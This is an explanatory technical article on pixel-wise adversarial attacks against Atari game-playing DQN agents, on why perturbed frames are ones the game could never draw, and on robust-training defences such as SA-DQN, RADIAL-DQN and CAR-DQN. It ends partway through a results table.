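# Invalid frames in pixel-wise attacks on Atari agents, and what they imply for defences

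## How an Atari agent sees the game and how its frames are attacked

A pixel-wise attack on an Atari agent makes small changes to the pixels of a video-game image after the game has drawn it and before it reaches the agent, the program that plays the game. The agent is a neural network that has learned to play from the picture alone, and changes too faint for a person to notice can turn it from a perfect player into one that loses every point. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2017, often on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and have proposed many defences. Almost every image these attacks produce is one the game could never have drawn, and researchers disagree about what use a defence should make of this.

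### From the console to the network

Researchers run Atari games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduces an interface that passes one of 18 joystick actions to the emulator and returns the screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, has a palette of 128 colours and changes 60 times per second of play. The interface also returns a reward, typically the change in score since the last frame. The console keeps the state of most games (positions, timers, lives) in just 128 bytes of memory, and the game code draws each screen from those bytes.

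An Atari screen has 33,600 coloured pixels, which makes computation slow, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shrank it first. They converted the colours to shades of grey, scaled the picture down to 110 × 84, and cropped it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They needed a square because their graphics-card code accepted only square images. Work on attacks still uses this format. The frame the agent receives is a grid of 7,056 pixels, each with a grey level from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

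A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. Mnih and colleagues therefore stacked the four latest frames into one input so that the network could work out motion. To save computation, they also had the agent choose an action only every few frames and repeat it in between. Many later agents also use stacked frames, but some don't. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained theirs on single frames in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and their Pong agent still won 21–0.

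### What a deep Q-network computes

The standard model of such a game is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the game's possible states, the actions available to the player, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, which makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

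A screen shows only part of the state, since the console's memory also holds information that isn't displayed. Papers on attacks mostly ignore this distinction and call the frame, or the stack of frames, the state. Their "true state" is the true frame, which the game produced, and their "perturbed state" is the perturbed frame that the attacker puts in its place.

The agent has to learn which action pays best in the long run, and the Q-function expresses exactly that. Q\*(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation:

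Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is any action available there, and E is the average over random outcomes. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates these values. It takes in the frames and outputs an estimated value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Training repeatedly compares the estimate for a move with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the following state, and adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap. Mnih and colleagues' DQN used the same architecture and settings for seven games. It beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the method as end-to-end because it goes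 from raw pixels to joystick actions without hand-made features or labels for objects such as balls and paddles.

A DQN maps several thousand pixel values to one value for each action, and it is trained on frames that the game really draws. It has no list of objects to check a frame against. The agent takes the action with the highest value, so an attacker can change its move by making another action's value the highest, even by a small margin.

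### What the attacker may and may not do

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by whether they target the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions, or the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions). Pixel-wise attacks target the observations.

At each step of an attacked game, the game produces the true frame s, and the attacker computes a perturbed frame s̃ from it. The agent receives s̃ instead of s and picks the action that its policy π prescribes for s̃. The game then carries out that action in the true state and produces the next true frame. The attacker can't move the ball or the paddle directly, so it affects the game only by changing which actions the agent picks. Zhang and colleagues call this a state-adversarial MDP, which is an ordinary MDP plus, for each state s, a set of frames that the attacker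 may show instead.

Work on these attacks usually assumes a strong attacker. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) assumes that the attacker knows how the game works, knows the agent's policy, and may alter every frame. The agent can train on the unaltered game. Sun and Zheng say a real attacker might get in through sensors or communication channels.

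*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which introduced this kind of attack, also tested an attacker who has access to the game but not to the agent's network, and who trains a substitute network to compute the perturbations. These perturbations lowered the score less than ones computed on the agent's own network, but they still cut it considerably in most games.

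What holds the attacker back is the budget ε, the most that any one pixel may change. The perturbed frame must lie in the ε-ball around the true frame:

B_ε(s) = { s̃ : ‖s̃ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

The norm ‖s̃ − s‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Any number of pixels may change, each independently of the others, so the "ball" is geometrically a box. Researchers usually rescale grey levels to run from 0 to 1, which is why they write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 1/255 is one grey level, so a pixel at level 100 may become 99 or 101. At 3/255 it may take any level from 97 to 103, and at 15/255 any level from 85 to 115, a shift of up to about 6 per cent of the range from black to white.

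Even the smallest of these budgets allows a huge number of images. If each pixel may go down one level, stay the same, or go up one level, the ball around a frame with no pure black or white pixels contains 3^7056 images, a number with 3,367 digits. The game can produce almost none of them.

Huang and colleagues found many cases in which ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, cut the agent's score by half or more. Rounding to whole grey levels removes a change this small, so the attack works only if the attacker alters the frame after the software has converted the levels to fractions. A budget of 1/255 is a more natural place to start because it is the smallest that allows a change of a whole level.

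### The standard test attacks

The budget limits how much the attacker may change a frame. An attack is a method for choosing one image inside the ball of allowed images, and three methods recur in the work on Atari.

MinBest is the later name for the attack of Huang and colleagues. It aims to make the agent's preferred action as improbable as possible, after converting the Q-values into probabilities. In a single step it moves each pixel by the full budget, up or down, whichever hurts more:

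s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇J)

where J is a quantity that grows as the preferred action loses probability, and the gradient ∇J gives its sensitivity to each pixel.

The harm from such a small step is easiest to see in a network that only adds up its pixels with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The attack changes each pixel so that all the changes move the sum in the same direction, shifting it by ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …). With 7,056 pixels and a budget of 1/255, the shift is about 28 times the average weight, ignoring sign, or as much as flipping 28 average pixels from black to white. Real networks are not linear, but Huang and colleagues point out that they often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions.

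Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, commonly ten. It recomputes the harmful direction at each step and moves the image back into the ε-ball whenever a step takes it outside. Sun and Zheng describe its aim as minimising Q(s, π(s̃)), which means making the agent respond to the perturbed frame with the action that is worth least in the true one.

MinBest and PGD both attack each frame separately. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call this myopic, because an attacker who plans ahead could lead the agent step by step into a trap. (They are not the Sun and Zheng of the 2024 paper.) Their attack, PA-AD, has a "director" and an "actor". The director uses reinforcement learning to learn in which direction to push the agent's action probabilities, and the actor computes a perturbed frame that pushes them that way. This split makes learning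 feasible because the director deals with at most 18 actions instead of thousands of pixels.

Researchers still use these older attacks to test defences. Sun and Zheng tested their 2024 defence against these three. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, built PGD and the single-step gradient method behind MinBest into a software library for comparing defences, though they ran it on a lunar lander and a driving task, not Atari. They also say that most studies rely on their own code, budgets and metrics. Scores from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

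### How to read the scores

Most of the evidence comes from two games, Pong and Freeway, which are scored on different scales. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road full of cars and earns a point per crossing. A good agent scores about 34.

An agent that ignores the screen does poorly in Pong but rather well in Freeway. Bellemare and colleagues measured the scores agents get by repeating a single action throughout the game, and the best such action earned 21.0 in Freeway, more than any of their learning agents. Sun and Zheng also report a reward of around 21 for always moving forward.

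| | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN, no attack | 21 | 34 |
| Best single action, repeated | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Random actions | −20.9 | 0.0 |
| Undefended DQN under PGD at 1/255 | −21 | 0 |

A score of 21 is perfect play in Pong, but in Freeway an agent can reach it while ignoring the frame. Sun and Zheng saw this in an agent designed to resist attacks. Under MinBest, it scored 19.8 in Freeway at a budget of 3/255 and 21.6 at 15/255, although a larger budget should hurt more. They explain that large perturbations had made the agent move forward regardless of what the frame showed.

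The result in the last row of the table prompted much of the work on defences. Zhang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD against an ordinary DQN over 50 games, with a budget of a single grey level, and the agent went from winning every point in Pong to losing every point. Sun and Zheng later got the same scores in both Pong and Freeway. The Pong score is the lowest possible, so larger budgets cannot show further damage. In Freeway, the agent scores 21 points less than it could have by ignoring the screen.

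No single attack is the most damaging in every case. In Sun and Zheng's tests on Pong at 1/255, the undefended DQN scored −18.2 under PA-AD, slightly better than under PGD. But PA-AD did far more damage to one hardened agent in Freeway at 3/255, which scored 9.5 under PA-AD and 30 under PGD. A high score under one attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and a defence is better judged by its lowest score across all the attacks tried on it.

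## Why a pixel-wise change almost always gives a frame the game cannot produce

Pong's picture includes a white bar that never changes during play, and every pixel in it has a greyscale value of 236. Sun and Zheng use this bar to illustrate the effect of a pixel-wise attack. PGD with a budget of 15/255 moves the bar's pixels to values anywhere from 221 to 251. A person would still see a white bar, but Pong only ever draws it at 236. Even one bar pixel at 235 would prove that the frame did not come straight from the game.

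### What counts as a valid frame

Sun and Zheng start from the states in which a game can begin. They call a state valid if the agent can reach it from one of these by following some policy, good or bad. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the same idea as a formula (Sun and Zheng are both among the authors):

S\* = { s ∈ S : d_π(s) > 0 for some policy π }

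Here S is the set of all states, including images that never occur in play, and d_π(s) is the share of time the game spends in state s if the agent follows policy π from the usual starting states. A state is valid if at least one policy gives it a share above zero.

A frame is valid if any policy can reach it. A Pong agent that always wins 21–0 never sees its opponent score, but a frame showing 0–20 is still valid because bad play can lead to it. The valid frames therefore include many that a given agent has never seen. An invalid frame, however, may look familiar and differ from a valid one in a single pixel.

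The definition extends to agents that receive four stacked frames. A stack is valid if the game could draw those four frames in that order. Four valid frames can make an invalid stack, for instance if the ball is at the left edge in one frame and at the right edge in the next.

Atari 2600 games are deterministic, so the history of play fully determines the next screen (*State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, 2015). Replaying the joystick moves that lead to a frame therefore proves it valid. Proving a frame invalid this way would mean ruling out every possible sequence of moves. It is much easier to find one feature in the frame that the game never produces, such as a bar pixel at 235.

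Sun and Zheng claim that perturbed frames fall outside the valid set "with high probability", especially when the attack limits how much each pixel can change. Sun and colleagues (2025) make the weaker claim that this happens "often", and extend it to attacks that rotate or shift the whole picture. Neither paper proves its claim.

### Counting the frames

Comparing the number of frames the console can draw with the number of images in the ε-ball supports the claim, though neither paper makes this comparison.

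The console has 128 bytes of memory, or 1,024 bits, so it can be in 2^1024 different states, which is about 10^308. The cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes, according to Bellemare and colleagues, but this is the game code, which does not change during play and so adds no states.

The picture also depends on a few things outside the memory. The video chip has registers, small stores for settings such as the colour of an object. According to a programmer's guide to the console, hosted by the fan site AtariAge (1993), a register keeps its setting until the program writes a new one, so a frame can depend on a setting that the memory no longer holds. Hemulator's *TIA (Television Interface Adapter)*, a technical description of the chip, lists 45 write addresses, from $00 to $2C in hexadecimal. Each takes at most eight bits, and many use fewer, so together they add at most 360 bits. The processor's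 own registers, the timer, the positions of the moving objects and the joystick add some more. Doubling the total to 2,048 bits generously allows for all of these and raises the number of possible states to about 10^616.

Each of these states leads to one screen. Converting the screen to grey, shrinking it and cropping it can make two different screens look the same, but can't produce two different frames from one screen. The agent can therefore receive at most 10^616 different frames from the game. The real number is far smaller, because this count includes memory states that no play can reach.

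The ball around a true frame contains far more images. At a budget of 1/255, even a pure black or white pixel has two permitted values, so the ball holds at least 2^7056 images. At 15/255 each pixel has at least 16 permitted values.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| States of the 128-byte memory | about 10^308 |
| The same, with the allowance for registers and the rest | about 10^616 |
| Images in the ball at 1/255 | at least 10^2124 |
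| Images in the ball at 15/255 | at least 10^8496 |

At the smallest budget, fewer than one image in 10^1507 in the ball would be valid, even if the ball contained every frame the console could draw. An attacker who picked an image from it at random would practically never pick a valid one.

The imbalance is greater for a single game. A frame of Pong shows a ball, two paddles that move only up and down, and two scores from 0 to 21. The ball can be in at most 33,600 places on the original screen, each paddle can be at no more than 210 heights, and there are 484 combinations of scores. These allow at most about 7 × 10^11 pictures.

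Stacking four frames barely changes the number of valid inputs, because the state at the first frame and the few actions that follow determine all four. But the stack has 28,224 pixels, so even if each pixel can change by at most 1/255, there are at least 10^8496 possible stacks.

The argument works because the console has so little memory. At 1/255, it would fail for a machine with 882 bytes of memory that could affect the picture, since that is 7,056 bits, or one for each pixel, and a modern driving simulator has vastly more. A second argument uses the white bar and does not depend on memory. Suppose the bar fills only one row of the frame, which is 84 pixels, and each pixel is equally likely to move down one level, stay the same or move up one level. The probability that all 84 keep the value 236 is then 3^−84, or about one in 10^40. At 15/255, with 31 equally likely values for each pixel,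 it is about one in 10^125.

### Attackers do not choose at random

Both arguments concern an image drawn at random, but a real attacker chooses one deliberately. The ball always contains at least one valid frame, the unchanged true frame, and may contain others that differ from it only faintly. Valid frames are extremely rare in the ball, but an attacker can still search for one.

The standard attacks almost always produce invalid frames because they do not search for frames the game can draw. MinBest moves each pixel by the full budget unless the network's sensitivity to that pixel is exactly zero. At a budget of 15/255, this changes a bar pixel from 236 to 221 or 251, so one bar pixel with nonzero sensitivity is enough to make the frame invalid. PGD can leave bar pixels anywhere between these values, but nothing in its objective favours 236. The count shows how unlikely these attacks are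 to produce a valid frame by accident.

An invalid frame can be close to a valid one. The attack changes each pixel of the true frame, which is valid, by no more than its budget, and some defences use this closeness to recover the true frame from the perturbed one.

### Which rules a perturbed frame breaks

A valid frame obeys several kinds of rule, and breaking any one of them makes it invalid. The simplest rule is that constant elements must not change. Every pixel of the bar in Pong must always be 236, so changing one by even a single level makes the frame invalid.

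The colours of moving objects are constrained too. The console has 128 colours and a greyscale frame has 256 levels, so at least half of the levels match no colour in the palette, and shifting a pixel by one level can easily produce one of these. A single game uses only a few of the colours. The chip also takes each object's colour from a register. In the AtariAge guide's example, a player object is drawn in red every time until the program changes the register. A paddle is therefore normally one even colour along each line, whereas a pixel-wise attack may brighten one of its pixels and darken the next. This rule is less strict at the edges of objects, because shrinking the screen to 84 × 84 blends neighbouring colours into greys that match neither.

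A frame is also invalid if it contains an extra object or lacks one that should be there. Pong never shows two balls or three paddles. With a budget of 15/255 an attacker can add only a faint speck, but other attacks limit the number of pixels changed and let each one change by any amount. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) reduced the limit to one pixel. Their attacker saw only the network's inputs and outputs. It chose the pixel's position and new value, between 0 and 255, with a genetic algorithm, which improves random guesses by selection, recombination and mutation. It skipped frames in which the agent was less sure of its action than on average.

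In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, altering one pixel cut the reward by more than half for all four agents, each trained by a different method. In another Breakout test, the attacker changed one pixel in only six of about 535 frames on average, and the DQN's score fell from 224 to 13.7.

Changing one pixel to any value gives only about 1.8 million images around a frame, far fewer than 10^308, so the count above does not apply to this attack. Most of these images are still invalid, because a lone bright pixel in an empty part of the screen belongs to no object in the game.

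The last rule applies only to agents that receive stacked frames. With a stack of four, each frame reaches the agent four times, moving from newest to oldest. In an unaltered game the four copies are identical. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that most earlier attacks compute a new perturbation for every stack and alter past frames that the agent may already have stored. The copies of a frame then differ slightly, which can't happen in the game. They consider it unrealistic to let an attacker write to the agent's memory, since such an attacker could replace the contents and wouldn't need subtle perturbations.

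Two of Tekgul and colleagues' attacks compute a fixed perturbation in advance and add it to whatever the game shows. One adds the same pattern to every frame, so a frame looks the same in every stack that contains it. The other uses a separate pattern for each of the four positions in the stack, so a frame's appearance changes as it moves from newest to oldest. But even the first attack alters the constant elements, so its frames are still invalid.

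### Why the ball stays where it is

The attacks make the agent choose a different action without changing what the frame shows about the game, because objects contrast strongly with the background. Pong's ball is the same white as the bar, and the video chip uses one colour register for the ball and the fixed scenery. The brown background has a grey level of roughly 90. If the ball moves by one pixel, pixels at its trailing edge drop from the ball's level of 236 to about 90, and pixels at its leading edge rise by the same amount, nearly 150 levels.

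An attacker with a budget of 15 levels can't imitate this. The pixels of the real ball stay at 221 or above, and no patch of background can go much above 105. The perturbed frame still has a bright ball in its true position and nothing like a ball anywhere else.

Sun and colleagues offer a definition that makes this precise. A perturbed frame differs in meaning from the true one if its closest valid frame, in ordinary straight-line distance, is some frame other than the true one. From this definition one can work out how faint the difference between two valid frames must be before an attacker can exploit it. Let dᵢ be the difference in pixel i between another valid frame and the true one. No perturbation within the budget ε can bring the image closer to the other frame than to the true one unless

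Σ dᵢ² < 2ε · Σ |dᵢ|

If the two frames differ by the same amount h in every pixel where they differ, the condition becomes h < 2ε. At a budget of 15/255, the attacker can move an image closer to another valid frame than to the original only if the two frames differ by less than 30 levels in those pixels. The number of differing pixels does not affect the condition, so the ball's small size does not help the attacker.

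Moving the ball changes pixels by much more than this limit. Shrinking the screen softens the ball's edges, but even if only a quarter of the contrast remained, the difference would be about 37 levels. The change could fall within the limit in a game with very faint objects, or in Pong with a much larger budget. With the budgets researchers normally use, Sun and Zheng are right that pixel-wise attacks can "barely change the semantics" of an Atari frame.

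The same is true of more detailed images. Sun and colleagues show a front-camera image from AirSim, a driving simulator, after a PGD attack at 15/255. The noise is easy to see, but the pedestrians at the crossing are still in the same positions.

Limiting how much each pixel can change preserves the frame's meaning. Qu and colleagues' attacker had no such limit, and on most of their six games it defeated the agents almost completely by changing four pixels or fewer. Pong's ball covers only a few pixels in the shrunken frame, so an attacker who can set a few pixels to any value could in principle erase the ball or paint a second one, which would change the frame's meaning.

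### Games in which perturbed states stay valid

Six numbers describe nearly everything in a frame of Pong: two coordinates for the ball, two paddle heights and two scores. But the agent receives 7,056 pixel values. Almost all of these values follow from the others, so changing them independently makes them inconsistent with each other.

A game that gives the agent its state directly has no such surplus. Sun and Zheng also test their methods on a GridWorld, a 10 × 10 map with walls, a piece of gold to find and a bomb to avoid. The state consists of the agent's two coordinates, and each move covers half a unit. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can therefore make the agent believe it is a full step away from its true position. Unless the false position lies inside a wall, the agent could be there. Sun and Zheng note that most perturbed states in this game are valid and that, taken together,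 they look much like the true ones. Even a small perturbation also changes the state's meaning, because the state contains only the agent's position. Attacked Atari frames, by contrast, are invalid but keep their meaning.

Go differs in another way, because its rules settle whether a position is valid. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, attacked Go programs by adding stones to positions from recorded games. Small changes to each pixel have no equivalent in Go, since any change to the board is visible. They treated a position as the list of moves that led to it and added two moves at the end, which were either a stone and a pass or one black and one white stone. Anyone can check such a position by replaying the list under the rules, whereas an Atari frame comes with no list of moves.

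Lan and colleagues also had to make sure that the extra stones did not change the meaning of the position. They accepted a stone only if it was about as useful as passing, judged by the strong program KataGo with 800 steps of lookahead search per position. The estimated chance of winning could change by at most 10 percentage points. Three amateur players then looked at 100 of the results. In 90 per cent of cases they quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless, and they accepted the rest after more thought.

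Even so, two meaningless stones were enough to mislead KataGo, running 50 steps of search, in more than half of the games that Lan and colleagues took from the self-play of AlphaGo Zero, another Go program. They tested positions one at a time and had no way to steer a real game towards them, so the result is not an attack on a game in progress. But every one of these positions was valid and would have passed a legality check, which means that a network can fail badly without receiving an impossible input.

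## First view: make the policy safe for every image in the ε-ball

The Go result supports the first view, that a defence for an Atari agent should ignore validity. On this view, a small change to the input can flip the agent's action, and that is a problem whether or not the game could have drawn the changed input.

### The case for ignoring validity

The attacker may send any image in the ε-ball, so the agent has to act well on all of them. Zhang and colleagues write B(s) for the set of frames the attacker may show in place of s, and in their Atari experiments B(s) is the whole ball. They want B(s) to contain only neighbours of s, so that the observation stays meaningful, but they do not require that the game could produce those frames.

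A single number, the budget, defines the ball, so the defender needs no model of what the game can draw. The ball's simple shape also lets the defender compute bounds that hold for every image in it. All the extra work happens during training, so when the agent plays, it runs its network once per frame, like any DQN. In Sun and Zheng's speed test on Pong, a defence of this kind processed 502 frames per second, compared with 6.6 for their own most thorough defence, which purifies each frame first.

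Zhang and colleagues also prove that an agent whose actions barely change within the ball cannot lose much. Even against the most damaging attacker, the loss in expected reward is at most

α · max over s · max over ŝ in B(s) of D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

The total variation distance D_TV measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the agent's action probabilities differ between the true frame s and the perturbed frame ŝ. The constant α is 2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible one-step reward.

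For a DQN, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is 19,802, while the discounted total reward cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore useful only if no image in any ball changes the action, in which case the loss is zero. The training methods below aim for this.

### SA-DQN: a penalty on actions that can change

The simplest approach is to attack the agent during training so that it learns from perturbed frames. Zhang and colleagues tried this, attacking half of the frames. The training made their Pong agent worse at the game, with a score of only 10.1 when it wasn't attacked, and the agent still lost 21–0 under PGD at 1/255.

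Their own method, SA-DQN (for "state-adversarial"), instead adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

R(θ) = Σ over s of max{ max over ŝ in B(s) · max over a ≠ a\*(s) of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*(s)) ], −c }

Here θ is the network's weights, s is a true frame from the batch, a\*(s) is the action the network scores highest on s, and c is a small positive constant. The inner part is the largest lead that any other action has over a\*(s) anywhere in the ball.

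Suppose a Pong agent has three actions and the network gives them these values:

| | Up | Stay | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frame | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Worst image in the ball, before training | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Worst image in the ball, after training | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Suppose the agent should move up. Before training, "down" leads "up" by 0.10 on the worst image in the ε-ball, so the penalty is 0.10 and the attacker can flip the action. After training, "up" leads the next-best action by 0.15 even on the worst image. If c is 0.1, the penalty has reached its minimum of −0.1, so widening the gap further would not reduce it.

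The ball holds far too many images to try one by one, so training has to estimate the worst case. It can do this with PGD, which finds a bad image but may miss the worst, or with convex relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler function that bounds it and so gives an upper limit on the worst case. In Freeway, the agent trained with PGD scored 33.9 without an attack and 23.7 under PGD at 1/255. The agent trained with convex relaxation scored 30.0 in both cases, about four fewer crossings per game than an ordinary DQN makes without an attack.

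### Carrying an interval through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes such bounds with little computation. For each layer of the network, it finds lower and upper limits on every unit's output that hold for all images in the ball. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use it in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* because it keeps training fast.

IBP starts with the range of levels that the budget allows each pixel. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels. To find the unit's highest possible output, IBP takes the top of the range for pixels with positive weights and the bottom for pixels with negative ones. The opposite choice gives the lowest output. The interval therefore extends ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to each side of the unit's normal output, which is exactly the largest shift an attacker can cause in a network that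 only computes a weighted sum of its pixels.

Networks of this kind usually set negative outputs to zero, so an interval from −0.2 to 0.5 becomes 0 to 0.5. The next layer treats these intervals as the first layer treated the pixel ranges. At the end, every action has a lower and an upper bound on its value. If "up" lies between 0.80 and 1.10 and every other action stays below 0.75, no image in the ball can change the agent's move.

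The bounds are always correct but often too wide. Suppose two units both copy a pixel with value x, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is 0 for every image. But IBP treats the two copies as independent. It bounds each one between x − ε and x + ε, so it bounds their difference between −2ε and 2ε.

This slack tends to build up from layer to layer and grows with the budget. In the example, the interval is fifteen times as wide at 15/255 as at 1/255. IBP therefore also guards against combinations of unit outputs that no image, valid or invalid, can cause.

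### RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN

SA-DQN's penalty applies whenever another action could overtake the preferred one, even if the two are about equally good. Oikarinen and colleagues see no harm in a switch between equally good actions. Their method, RADIAL-DQN, penalises the overlap between two actions' intervals in proportion to how much worse the second action is:

L_adv = average over recorded moves of Σ over y of Q_diff(s, y) · max(0, Q_upper(s, y) − Q_lower(s, a) + η)

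Here a is the action taken, y is any other action, and Q_diff is the amount by which a is better than y on the true frame (zero if it isn't better). Q_upper and Q_lower are the IBP bounds, and η is a safety margin equal to half of Q_diff. The full training loss is a weighted average of this term and the ordinary DQN loss.

Suppose "up" has a value of 1.00 with a lower bound of 0.90, "down" has a value of 0.70 with an upper bound of 0.85, and "stay" has a value of 0.98 with an upper bound of 1.10. Counting the safety margin, "down" overlaps with "up" by 0.10 and "stay" by 0.21. Multiplying each overlap by the action's Q_diff, 0.30 for "down" and 0.02 for "stay", gives penalties of 0.03 and about 0.004. Training therefore mainly separates the bounds of "down" from those of "up", even though "stay" overlaps twice as much.

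RADIAL-DQN was also cheaper to train. On the same hardware, the full training took 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN.

Both methods mainly smooth the network's response. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, point out a second weakness in the task itself. They compare it to crossing a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better when the traveller can see clearly, but the wide one is better in fog, however smooth the traveller's reactions are.

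*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) introduces WocaR-DQN, which trains a second Q-function to estimate how much reward the agent would still get under the worst possible attack from then on. This Q-function learns from moves already recorded, so it needs no extra play. The agent's training combines this estimate with the ordinary one, which favours actions that remain good even if later frames are perturbed. According to Sun and Zheng, the method also gives more weight to the states that matter most.

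### CAR-DQN and the consistency assumption

Making an agent safe may reduce its reward when it isn't attacked, and Zhang and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general. Their example has three states and two actions, and the attacker may show any state in place of any other. With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 without an attack and 0 under one. Choosing actions at random has a value of 50 in both cases, because the attacker can't mislead an agent that ignores what it sees. They also prove that under attack there may be no policy that is best in every state.

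The attacker in this example can completely change what the observation means. A pixel-wise attack on an Atari game usually can't. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, build their theory on this difference. They observe that the true state and the perturbed one usually have the same best action. The 2024 conference version of their work, which the 2025 paper extends, stated this as a "consistency assumption". The extension puts it into the definition of the attacker, who may now use only images from the set

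B\*(s) = { s′ ∈ B(s) : the best action under Q\* is the same for s′ as for s }

With this restriction, they prove that a best policy under attack always exists and is the same as the best policy without an attack. A policy could then be safe without losing any reward, and SA-DQN's four lost crossings in Freeway would be due to a flaw in the method. They also argue that the restriction hardly matters, because the exceptional states make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks.

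The definition uses Q\*(s′, a), the future reward from s′, but an invalid frame has no future because no game state corresponds to it. Li and colleagues treat states as points in a continuous space and assume that each has rewards and successors. For Atari, one could give an invalid image the values of its closest valid frame. If that frame is still the true one, the best action must be the same, so consistency follows because semantic changes are rare. Even if it is a different frame, the best action often stays the same, since a ball one pixel higher usually calls for the same move. So although these methods never check validity, the claim that a policy can be made safe without losing reward depends on how far apart the valid frames are.

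An ordinary DQN aims for the same best policy, yet attacks defeat it easily. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that reduces the average error, which can be tiny even if a few images have large errors. If 999 images have no error and one has an error of 5, the average is 0.005, but an attacker will look for that image. Invalid images don't occur in ordinary training, so the average doesn't include errors on them.

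The CAR-DQN paper shows that a robust policy requires a small maximum error, called the infinity measurement error. Computing that maximum exactly is impractical, so CAR-DQN minimises a substitute. The paper reports that this method improves on earlier ones both with and without attacks.

### What a guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues measure how often their bounds guarantee that no attack within the budget can change the agent's action. At a budget of 1/255, the rate for the SA-DQN agent trained with convex relaxation was 100 per cent in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent in Bank Heist and 47.5 per cent in Road Runner. In Pong this also guarantees the score, because if no attack within the budget can change any move, the attacked game is identical to the unattacked one, which the agent wins 21–0. Testing the agent against particular attacks cannot guarantee this, because a stronger attack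 might always exist.

The guarantee covers only the games the agent played and the budget used for the calculation. It also breaks down quickly once some actions are uncertain, because a single changed action can send the game down a different path, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the game. Zhang and colleagues consider a guaranteed total reward impossible for most tasks.

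Oikarinen and colleagues approximate the worst case with a measure called Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At each frame, they use the bounds to list the actions an attacker might be able to cause, and make the agent take the one with the lowest value. This needs only one run through the game. In Road Runner at 1/255, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD but 0 on this measure, while RADIAL-DQN scored about 45,000 on both. If the bounds are loose, the list may include actions that no image in the ε-ball can cause, so the zero doesn't prove that a real attack could reduce SA-DQN's score to 0. The measure isn't a strict guarantee either, since in a small test on Freeway it overestimated the worst-case reward in 3 of 40 episodes at some budgets.

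A good score under PGD can be weak evidence of robustness. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested an undefended Pong agent trained with A3C, a different learning algorithm. It scored a perfect 21 under PGD at 3/255, but −21 on the greedy measure at only 1/255.

Newer certificates put a lower bound on the total reward itself. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) have the agent add random noise to each observation before acting. This smooths its behaviour enough to bound a measure of total reward that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. They tested the method on a lunar lander, a pole-balancing task and a machine-replacement problem, none of which uses images.

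Their budget also differs in limiting the combined size of all changes over an episode. Changing each of 7,056 pixels by 1/255 moves a frame a straight-line distance of 84/255, or 0.33. Over 1,000 such frames, the combined straight-line distance is about 10.4, whereas their lunar lander tests used budgets below 1. They also assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, to make the calculation manageable. We can therefore conclude little from these bounds about an Atari game in which the attacker alters every frame.

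### How the methods score

Sun and Zheng tested SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN in Pong and Freeway, but not CAR-DQN. In Pong under PGD, SA-DQN kept its score of 21 at 1/255 and 3/255 but fell to −20.8 at 15/255. RADIAL-DQN likewise fell to −21. The table gives each agent's lowest score under PGD, MinBest and PA-AD.

| | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 15/255 |
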